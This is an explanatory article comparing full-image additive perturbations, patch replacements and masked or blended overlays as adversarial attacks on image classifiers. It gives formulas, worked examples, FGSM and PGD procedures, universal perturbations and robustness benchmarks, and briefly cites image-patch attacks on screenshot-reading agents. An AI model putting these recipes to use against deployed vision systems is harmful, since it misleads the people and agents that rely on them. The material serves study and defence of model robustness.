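# Additive, patch and overlay perturbations of images: what each lets an attacker change

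## What is an adversarial perturbation of an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone makes to an image so that a machine-learning model will get it wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced that term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see. The best-known example in the field is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), where a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

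Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has very little effect on a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

Attackers change images in three main ways. A full-image additive perturbation adds a small amount to potentially every pixel, like faint noise over a photograph. A patch replacement puts new content where part of the image was, as a sticker does on a road sign. A masked additive overlay makes a faint change inside one region and leaves the rest alone, as when someone uploads a slightly altered picture to a web page whose text and buttons they cannot touch. (A semi-transparent tint over a region, the blended overlay, is a close relative of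 the last.)

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 1,440,000 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible step between values is about 0.004.

A classifier turns these numbers into one score per class. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the score is −96.8. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 437.9.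 The classifier labels the image "dog" because that score is higher, by 534.7 points.

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to answer "cat" instead of "dog". The dog weights minus the cat weights are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0. The signs give the best direction for each pixel, so the attacker darkens the first three and brightens the fourth. Changing each pixel by one unit closes the 534.7-point gap between the dog and cat scores by only 7.1 points. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research datasets, has 3,072 numbers. With weight differences of the same average size, changing each number by one unit would shift the gap by about 5,450 points.

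Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of small perturbations by starting with a linear model. If an image has n numbers, the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though each number still changes by only ε. The original image's contributions to the score partly cancel because some weights pull it up and others down, but the attacker chooses signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. It is less clear whether this is the full explanation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list several rival explanations in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and call the question open.

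A neural network has no short list of weights to read off, so the attacker uses a gradient instead. The network converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss function measures how bad the answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower this loss. The attacker keeps those weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the loss rises. In an example from MIT lecture notes, the classifier labels the altered image of a pig as an airliner.

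The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. The entry's sign indicates whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss, and its size indicates how fast. Backpropagation, a procedure developers already use for training, computes all the entries together efficiently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers use the same kind of gradient to explain a model's decisions, because large entries mark the pixels that matter most to the current answer. The gradient describes the model well close to the host image but may mislead further out, which is one reason many attacks take several small steps and recompute it each time. All of this also applies to models that aren't classifiers, as long as the attacker has a loss to differentiate.

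### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the host image and δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the host. A norm boils that list down to a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three that the field uses widely:

- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
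- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that changed at all.

Take a host of three grey pixels, (0.5, 0.1, 0.7), and three ways to alter it.

| Perturbation δ | Altered image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 3 |
| (0, 0.173, 0) | (0.5, 0.273, 0.7) | 0.173 | 0.173 | 1 |
| (0, 0.9, 0) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel at the budget, ε, but lets the attacker change every pixel. An ℓ2 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can spread thinly or concentrate in one spot. The first two rows have the same ℓ2 norm. An ℓ0 limit caps only the number of changed pixels. The last two rows have the same ℓ0 count, although one is a mild brightening and the other takes a pixel from nearly black to white. Under an ℓ0 limit, the changed pixels can also be scattered over the image or packed together in a block.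 *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) studies this contrast.

For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, whereas others count each colour value separately. The ℓ2 norm depends on resolution. A change of 0.01 to every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55 on a 32 by 32 colour image and 12 on the 800 by 600 photograph, though it is equally faint in both.

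None of the norms is a good model of human sight. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one with parts blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, but a person would hardly notice the shift. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and that they use these three norms because earlier work did.

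### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the correct one. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other. A targeted attack can be much harder, for example if it has to make the model classify a dog as an aeroplane. Targeted results also depend on how the target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report figures for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

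In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the real one, a property called transferability. Transfer is often only partial. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits for two small networks that differed in the width of their layers. Digits made for the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, and digits made for the narrower network fooled the wider one 6.6% of the time. Most real attackers are closer to having black-box access, but researchers also test white-box attacks because defenders want to know the worst case.

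Most of these attacks tailor the perturbation to one image. A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to work on many, so an attacker can prepare it in advance without knowing which image it will be added to, and needs no further computation at the time of the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such perturbations from 10,000 training images, with no value allowed to move by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale, and added them to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The predicted label changed for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30% of labels on one network. All six networks are at least a decade old, so these percentages don't describe current ones.

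Fooling one model on many images is also different from fooling many models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested both, and a perturbation they built for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels assigned by each of the five other networks in the study.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Studies differ in which attempts they include and what they count as success.

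Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give a formula for an attack's success rate that divides by all the images in the test set, so images that the model already got wrong before the attack count as successes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' "fooling ratio" is the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, also reports a "fooling rate" and cites their work for the name, but its formula uses only images that the model initially classified correctly. For targeted attacks, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) counts a success only when the model predicts the wrong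 class that the attacker intended.

Different measures of an attack's success can give very different results. In an invented example, a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. After an attack, it mislabels 40 of those 80. It still mislabels the other 20, giving 5 of them a new wrong label. Of all 100 images, 12 get the label the attacker wanted.

| What the study counts | Success rate | Counted this way by |
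|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the attack, out of all images | 60% | Cinà and colleagues |
| Wrong after the attack, out of those first right | 50% | *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*; *SAIPAS* |
| Label changed, out of all images | 45% | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| In the attacker's chosen class, out of all images | 12% | *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* |

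A model with a targeted success rate of zero may still misclassify every image, as long as it never picks the class the attacker wanted. Counting only initially correct images is probably the fairest of these rules for a single model, but it has a drawback when there are several, because each model gets different images right to begin with and so may be scored on a different set. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) warns of this even though it runs its ImageNet models on the same 1,000 photographs. Object detectors need a different measure because they draw boxes around many things at once. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers report the drop in mean average precision, a combined score for finding objects and labelling them correctly.

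A success rate also means little unless the budget ε is given, because an attack can do well at one value of ε and badly at another, as Cinà and colleagues stress. Results also depend on the software. They scored attacks by how close each came to the best result that any tested attack achieved across all budgets, and one well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another on the same dataset. So a low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack's code has a bug.

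### Where, and what

Many papers define adversarial perturbations as small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one. A sticker on a road sign does not fit that description, though the attacker's aim is the same. Wiyatno and colleagues include such cases by distinguishing imperceptible perturbations from inconspicuous ones, which a person may well see but has no reason to suspect. Liu and colleagues instead classify attacks by form, into perturbation, which shifts the input's existing values, and replacement, which swaps part of the input for a pattern, as with specially made glasses or a patch on clothing. A faint change confined to one region falls between these two classes because it shifts existing values but, like replacement, affects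 only part of the image.

It is easier to consider separately where the attacker may change the image and what the attacker may put there. Faint noise can cover the whole photograph but must stay very close to the original image. A sticker can show anything a printer can produce, but only within a limited area. A masked additive overlay has both restrictions, so the attacker can make only small changes within a limited area.

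Where an attacker can change an image and how faint the change is usually have different causes. The situation determines where the attacker can make changes. Someone who uploads one picture to a web page controls every pixel of that picture and none outside it. They could upload a completely different picture, so the situation doesn't force the change to be faint. A change is faint because the attacker wants to get it past someone who will look at the picture, or because a researcher limited its size in the experiment.

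## How do the three formulas differ?

Each of the three main kinds of change can be written as a short formula. As before, x is the host image and δ is the list of changes to its values. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the attacker may change (the region R) and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, so m⊙δ keeps the changes inside R and sets the others to zero.

- Full-image additive perturbation: x + δ, where no entry of δ is larger than the budget ε in either direction.
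- Patch replacement: (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p. The first term keeps the host outside the region, and the second puts the attacker's content p inside it.
- Masked additive overlay: x + m⊙δ, with a budget on δ as before but changes only inside the region.

The blended overlay, (1 − αm)⊙x + αm⊙p, is a variant of the replacement formula with a semi-transparent patch. Each pixel inside the region becomes a mixture of the host image and the patch content, weighted by the opacity α. At α = 1 this is ordinary replacement. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) lowers α to make a patch harder to see.

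Suppose the image is a row of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and the region is the last two. Let ε be 0.1, α be 0.4, and p be (0, 1), a black pixel followed by a white one.

| Form | One possible result | Values each pixel can take |
|---|---|---|
| Full-image additive | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0) | 0.1–0.3, 0.4–0.6, 0.4–0.6, 0.8–1.0 |
| Patch replacement | (0.2, 0.5, 0, 1) | 0.2, 0.5, 0–1, 0–1 |
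| Masked additive overlay | (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4–0.6, 0.8–1.0 |
| Blended overlay | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.94) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3–0.7, 0.54–0.94 |

Each blended value is 60% host and 40% content, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 for the third pixel and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 for the fourth. With other content, each of these pixels could take any value in a range 0.4 wide, whose position depends on the host. The fourth pixel is already bright, so a tint can darken it by up to 0.36 but brighten it by at most 0.04. The masked overlay, with its budget of 0.1, can brighten it by more.

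### The images within reach

The last column of the table describes a reachable set, meaning all the images an attacker can make from one host with one formula. For a full-image perturbation, each pixel can take any value within ε of where it started, cut off at 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.98 can go up by only 0.02, whatever the budget, because an image file has no value brighter than white. (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, also tested patches with values outside this range, which no real picture could contain.)

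Attack code usually enforces the cut-off by clipping: it computes x + δ, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This works well for a per-pixel budget, where each pixel can be clipped independently, but less well for a budget on the total change. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, studied the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, with a budget of 12 on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Without the cut-off, an attacker would use all 12 on the single value with the largest gradient, pushing it far outside the allowed range. With the cut-off, the best first step is to push that value to 0 or 1, then do the same to the value with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out. On a random host image, that takes roughly two dozen values. Earlier attacks applied the budget first and clipped afterwards, which wasted some of the budget and put some of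 the permitted images out of reach. Croce and Hein argue that earlier work therefore overestimated how robust some models were to ℓ1 attacks.

With replacement, the attacker can set pixels inside the region to any values from 0 to 1, regardless of what the host showed there, but can't change anything outside it. *CertMask* (2025), which proposes a certified defence against patches, allows arbitrary content in a rectangle and assumes only that the defender knows the rectangle's size. The defender usually doesn't know where the patch will be, so *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) defines the reachable set to include every position, even on top of the main object. A 50 by 50 pixel square has 30,625 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for classifiers.

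Counting the reachable images is a poor way to compare the forms. If a 224 by 224 colour image is uniformly mid-grey and ε is 8/255, an additive perturbation can set each of the image's 150,528 numbers to any of 17 8-bit values, so the number of possible images has about 185,000 digits. A patch that replaces one 50 by 50 square can set each of 7,500 numbers to any of 256 values, which gives a count with only about 18,000 digits. But the additive perturbation produces only slightly noisy copies of the host, while the patch can show any picture that fits in the square.

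### Replacement is addition without a budget

The replacement formula can also take this form:

(1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p = x + m⊙(p − x)

A replacement is therefore a masked additive change with δ = p − x. In the row of pixels, it changes the region from (0.5, 0.9) to (0, 1), so δ is (−0.5, 0.1). The blended overlay multiplies this δ by α, which gives a change of (−0.2, 0.04).

Two pixel values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a masked overlay with ε = 1 can produce exactly the same images as replacement. With a smaller ε, it can produce only some of them. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, define a patch attack as a masked additive change and set ε to 1 to remove the restriction. They attacked a VGG-19 classifier of 32 by 32 photographs through a rectangle covering at most 6.25% of the image. The attack succeeded 15.9%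 of the time with ε = 8/255, 25.6% with 16/255, 62.8% with 64/255 and 82.2% with no restriction.

Allowing an attacker more kinds of changes never weakens the best possible attack, but the attacker still has to find that attack. Arvinte and colleagues also tried a method by Carlini and Wagner that penalises large changes instead of forbidding them. It succeeded in 50.1% of attempts with the penalty and 46.3% without, even though dropping the penalty gave the attacker more freedom. The version with the penalty repeated its search at several penalty strengths, which may explain the difference.

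These relations also determine which other attacks a certified defence covers. A proof that no replacement in a region can change the prediction also covers every masked or blended overlay in that region, but not full-image noise, which changes pixels outside it. A proof against full-image noise with budget ε covers masked overlays with the same budget, but not patches.

### One patch or one perturbation for many hosts

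Replacement and addition are equivalent only for one host at a time, because δ = p − x depends on the host. This matters when an attacker prepares one patch or one δ and uses it on many images. If a second host's region is (0.2, 0.4), pasting p = (0, 1) onto it gives (0, 1), just as on the first host. Adding δ = (−0.5, 0.1), which had the same effect as the patch on the first host, gives (−0.3, 0.5), which clips to (0, 0.5).

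The regions of the two hosts originally differ by (0.3, 0.5). Replacement wipes out this difference. Adding a small change such as (0.1, 0.1) to both leaves the difference as it was, and a blended overlay with α = 0.4 shrinks it to 60%, or (0.18, 0.30). (Clipping can reduce the difference further in very dark or bright places.)

A fixed patch gives the model the same content inside the region every time, while the surroundings vary. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used this to train a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work against any background. A universal perturbation, by contrast, has to work on top of whatever each host image already shows.

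Replacement also destroys information. If a patch covers the object in the photograph, the model has no pixels left from which to recover it. A faint additive change leaves the object in view, so the attacker has to make the model misread it.

### The largest gain on a linear score

We can compare the three formulas exactly when the score is linear, w·x. If the score compares two classes, w is the difference between their weights. A change δ to the image raises the score by w·δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all pixels, so the attacker can choose the best change for each pixel separately.

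With a full-image perturbation, the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the largest possible gain is

ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over all pixels).

This is the result that Goodfellow and colleagues derived. With a masked overlay, the sum runs over the region only:

ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over R).

With replacement, the attacker makes a pixel white if its weight is positive and black if its weight is negative. Write rᵢ for the room the pixel has to move in the useful direction: 1 − xᵢ if the weight is positive, xᵢ if it is negative. The largest gain is

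sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ over R,

and for a blended overlay it is α times as much. The two formulas with ε assume that every pixel has at least ε of room. Where a pixel has less, rᵢ takes the place of ε.

In the four-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, the effect of replacing a pixel depends heavily on how far its value can move. The pixels are 56, 231, 24 and 2 on the 0–255 scale, and the attacker has to close a gap of 534.7 points. Moving every pixel by 8 units closes 56.8 points. Changing only the fourth pixel, from 2 to 255, closes 506, because its weight difference is 2.0 and it can rise by 253 units. The third pixel's weight difference is the same size, but the attacker needs to darken it and it can fall by only 24 units, so replacing it closes only 48 points. Replacing both the second and fourth pixels closes 921.8 points and changes the answer to "cat".

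Now suppose that all the weights have the same size, c, and that the host is mid-grey, so every pixel has room of 0.5. An image with n numbers gains at most εcn from full-image noise. A patch covering a share s of the image gains at most 0.5scn. The two are equal when

s = 2ε.

To match full-image noise of ε = 8/255, a standard budget in this research, a patch has to cover 6.3% of the image, or about a 56 by 56 square in a 224 by 224 image. It has to cover 3.1% at half that budget and 12.5% at twice the budget. A masked overlay with a budget of 32/255 would have to cover a quarter of the image to match the 8/255 noise.

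The comparison also depends on the host image. On a blank white page, pixels can only get darker, so if half the weights are positive, clipping removes half of the gain from full-image noise. A patch has the same total effect as on mid-grey, because the pixels it should brighten can't change but those it should darken can change twice as much. The patch therefore matches the noise when it covers a fraction ε of the image instead of 2ε, or 3.1% for a budget of 8/255.

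### Comparing the sizes

The order of the three forms by size of change depends on the norm. The table below gives the largest possible changes to a mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a 50 by 50 pixel region. The last column gives the gain in a linear score when every weight has absolute value 1.

| Form | Pixels changed | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 norm | Largest linear gain |
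|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image additive, ε = 8/255 | 50,176 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| Patch replacement | 2,500 | 0.5 | 43.3 | 3,750 |
| Masked additive overlay, ε = 32/255 | 2,500 | 0.125 | 10.9 | 941 |
| Blended overlay, α = 0.4 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1,500 |

When every changed value moves by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm is that amount times the square root of the number of changed values. This gives 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2, for the noise and 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43.3, for the patch. A patch's largest possible ℓ2 norm is lowest on a mid-grey square and would be 86.6 on an all-white or all-black one.

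The noise and the masked overlay have almost the same ℓ2 norm, but the noise can move this linear score five times as far. The patch has more than three times the noise's ℓ2 norm and still moves the score less. With equal weights, how far the score can move depends on the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm understates that sum when there are many tiny changes. Two attacks of different forms can therefore differ in strength even if they have equal ℓ2 norms or equal values of ε.

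### Why real networks depart from this

The linear calculation is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. A full-image perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%. For deep networks, the linear calculation is only a first approximation.

The weights are never equal, so even in a linear model, an attacker who can choose the region will put it where the weights are large. If the weights there are three times the image's average, a patch needs to cover only 2.1% of the image, instead of 6.3%, to match full-image noise with a budget of 8/255.

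Weights also tend to shrink as images grow, because developers usually start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs. The effect of noise should therefore grow with the square root of the number of pixel values, not in proportion to it as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved it for a wide class of untrained networks, and found that the pattern persisted after ordinary training. The 2ε result doesn't change, because smaller weights reduce the effects of noise and patches alike.

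A bigger difficulty is that a deep network's gradient, which plays the role of a linear model's weights, changes as the image changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that for very small ε, the largest increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, just as in the linear case. They acknowledge that for larger changes, the curvature of the loss could matter more than the gradient. It didn't in their experiments, but they deliberately studied changes too faint to notice.

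In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) searched for the perturbation within the budget that gave the largest gap between the loss the gradient predicts and the network's actual loss. They tested networks that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the gap was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained against attacks of four steps or more. A gap of 10 is very large, since a cross-entropy loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The linear approximation can therefore fail badly even for small changes, depending on how developers trained the network. A patch changes pixels much more, by half the range or more, so the gradient at the original image predicts its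 effect even less reliably.

The structure of a network can also spread a patch's influence well beyond its region. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, computes many local features, each summarising part of the image, and averages them to classify it. Xiang and colleagues note that each feature depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than an entire 224 by 224 image. Even a small patch can therefore affect most features, although it has much less influence on those centred far away.

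In an attack on ResNet-50, a patch covering 3% of the pixels in each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs raised the share of local features that pointed to the wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. The network's final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the photographs, partly because the patch produced extremely large values in some features, and a few such values can dominate an average. Nothing comparable can happen in a linear score, where a pixel's weight and how far it can change strictly limit its contribution.

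A patch can also affect the rest of the image through attention in transformers, the architecture behind most recent vision and language models. Attention lets each part of the image draw on the other parts in proportions that add up to 1, so if one part gets more attention, the rest get less. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) built patches for DETR, a transformer-based object detector, that pull attention from across the image towards a single spot. The detector then misses other objects, including ones the patch doesn't touch.

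All of these effects except the shrinking weights can make a patch stronger than it is in the equal-weights calculation. Unequal weights and steep gradients can also strengthen full-image noise, so the linear result doesn't show which form is more effective against a given network.

### What papers call a patch

The formulas distinguish the attacks more reliably than their names do. In their 2020 survey, Liu and colleagues write a perturbation attack as x + Δx, where Δx is usually small, and a replacement attack with the same masked formula as above. Since replacement is also a masked addition, the real difference between the two classes is the limit on the change. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), which proposes a way to detect patches, explicitly describes its patch attacks as replacing a region, with no norm limiting the pixel values inside it.

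Many other papers use "patch" for a bounded change. Arvinte and colleagues use the word for both bounded and unbounded changes. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, use "malicious image patches" for bounded changes inside part of a screenshot. *PBCAT* (2025), on training object detectors to resist attacks, adds a small change across each whole training image and a masked "patch perturbation". The notation can also be unclear. *IAP* (2025), short for "invisible adversarial patch", writes the patch as δ with a plus sign but describes it as placed on the image, which suggests replacement rather than addition.

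Even a stated budget can mislead, because some researchers measure it from an image that the attacker chose. Brown and colleagues made camouflaged patches by keeping the finished patch within ε of a starting picture, but the patch didn't have to resemble the part of the photograph that it covered. Similarly, *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps its patch within about 32/255 of the picture that the optimisation started from.

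If q is the attacker's starting picture, the formula for such a patch is

(1 − m)⊙x + m⊙(q + δ),

where δ has a budget of ε. Suppose the host's region is (0.5, 0.9), as in the row of pixels, the attacker picks q = (0.1, 0.2), and ε is 0.1. The finished region can be anywhere from (0, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.3). It is always within 0.1 of the attacker's picture, but its second pixel may be as much as 0.8 away from the host. If the attacker can choose any q, the set of reachable images is the same as for unrestricted replacement, however small ε is. The budget then only ensures that the result looks like the picture the attacker picked. That may be enough to get it past a person, who would see an ordinary picture and would have no reason to compare it with what was there before.

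## What can small changes to every pixel do?

A white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce an ordinary image classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to zero on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. These figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack. The two standard methods for finding such perturbations are short and differ mainly in how many times they compute the gradient.

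### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It takes one step:

1. Run the host image through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the host.
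5. Clip anything below 0 or above 1.

The altered image is clip(x + ε·sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen class and subtracts ε·sign(∇L) instead of adding it.

Only the signs matter here because, as with a linear score, the attacker gains most by moving every pixel the full ε.

Suppose a network gives a 224 by 224 colour photograph a 98% probability of "dog" and 2% of "cat". The network computes a score for each class, and in the usual conversion to probabilities, each extra point in the gap between two scores multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Suppose also that moving one pixel value from 0 to 1 shifts the gap by 0.01 on average. Changing one value by 1/255 then shifts it by only 0.00004. But the image has 150,528 values, and if each moves by 1/255 in the direction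 that favours "cat", the gap shifts by 5.9. That multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 365 and raises its probability to 88%. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the shifts cancel and the gap typically changes by about 0.015, which changes the odds by 1.5%.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies entirely on the gradient at the host image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, write each step as

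xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α·sign(∇L)),

where xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. P stands for projection, which returns the image to the permitted set. With a per-pixel budget, this means resetting any value that has drifted more than ε from the host to the nearest permitted value, then clipping to the range from 0 to 1.

Take two pixels that both start at 0.5, with a budget of 0.1. Suppose that changing the first by a and the second by b raises the loss by a + 0.2b − 10ab. At the host, both gradient entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The loss goes up by only 0.02, because the last term cancels most of the gain. PGD with a step size of 0.04 does better:

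| Step | Gradient signs | Change before projection | Change after projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.032 |
| 2 | +, − | (0.08, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.080 |
| 3 | +, − | (0.12, −0.04) | (0.10, −0.04) | 0.132 |
| 4 | +, − | (0.14, −0.08) | (0.10, −0.08) | 0.164 |
| 5 | +, − | (0.14, −0.12) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.180 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel changes sign, so PGD starts moving that pixel in the opposite direction. The final rise is nine times FGSM's with the same budget. On a real network, PGD can still get stuck before reaching the best perturbation, so attackers often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

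### Access and fine detail

A full-image attack requires write access to the whole digital image, which someone who uploads a photograph has. An attacker who can only put an object in front of a camera can't add faint noise to the sky or the rest of the street.

The perturbation also has to reach the model mostly intact, and many systems resize images first. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels in a 2 by 2 block by +8, −8, −8 and +8 on the 0–255 scale. Halving the image's width and height by averaging each block cancels these changes. A change of +8 to all four pixels would survive, so resizing mainly removes fine patterns.

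JPEG compression also removes fine patterns. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step is 40, a fine pattern has strength 5 in the host, and the attacker raises it to 15. Both round to 0, so the change disappears. If the attacker instead raises a strength of 15 to 25, the two round to 0 and 40, so compression makes the change larger. But fine patterns are weak in most photographs, so the first case is much more common.

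Printing an image and photographing the print does more damage. The printer and camera shift the colours and blur the detail, and the lighting may alter pixel values by more than the budget. The new pixels also don't line up with the old ones. If the photograph is off by one pixel, each pixel gets the change meant for its neighbour, and the perturbation works against the attacker wherever the pixel needed a change of the opposite sign.

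Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, describe ordinary classifiers as robust to noise and JPEG compression but not secure against crafted changes. A defender can therefore usually compress incoming images with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who knows that images will be resized or compressed can include that step in the gradient calculation, or use coarser patterns that survive it, so neither defense is dependable.

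### One perturbation for many images

To make a universal perturbation, the attacker searches for a single δ, within the same budget, that maximizes the average loss over a set of training images. The procedure is similar to PGD, but each step uses the gradient from a different image or the average gradient over several. The attacker then tests δ on images outside the training set.

The single δ is a compromise between images. Suppose three pixels have gradients of (3, 2, −1) for one image and (1, −4, −1) for another. A separate perturbation for each image would follow the signs of that image's gradient and gain 6 units of loss per unit of budget on both. The average gradient is (2, −1, −1), so a shared perturbation raises the first pixel and lowers the other two. It gains 6 on the second image but only 2 on the first, because the middle pixel moves the wrong way. With thousands of images,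 the perturbation has to rely on directions that raise the loss for most of them.

The attacker still has to add δ to each entire image, so a universal perturbation needs the same write access and is just as vulnerable to resizing and compression.

### How robust are the best classifiers?

RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that includes versions of PGD, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. The leaders in spring 2026 were:

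| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model without an attack | Date of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 22 May 2026 |

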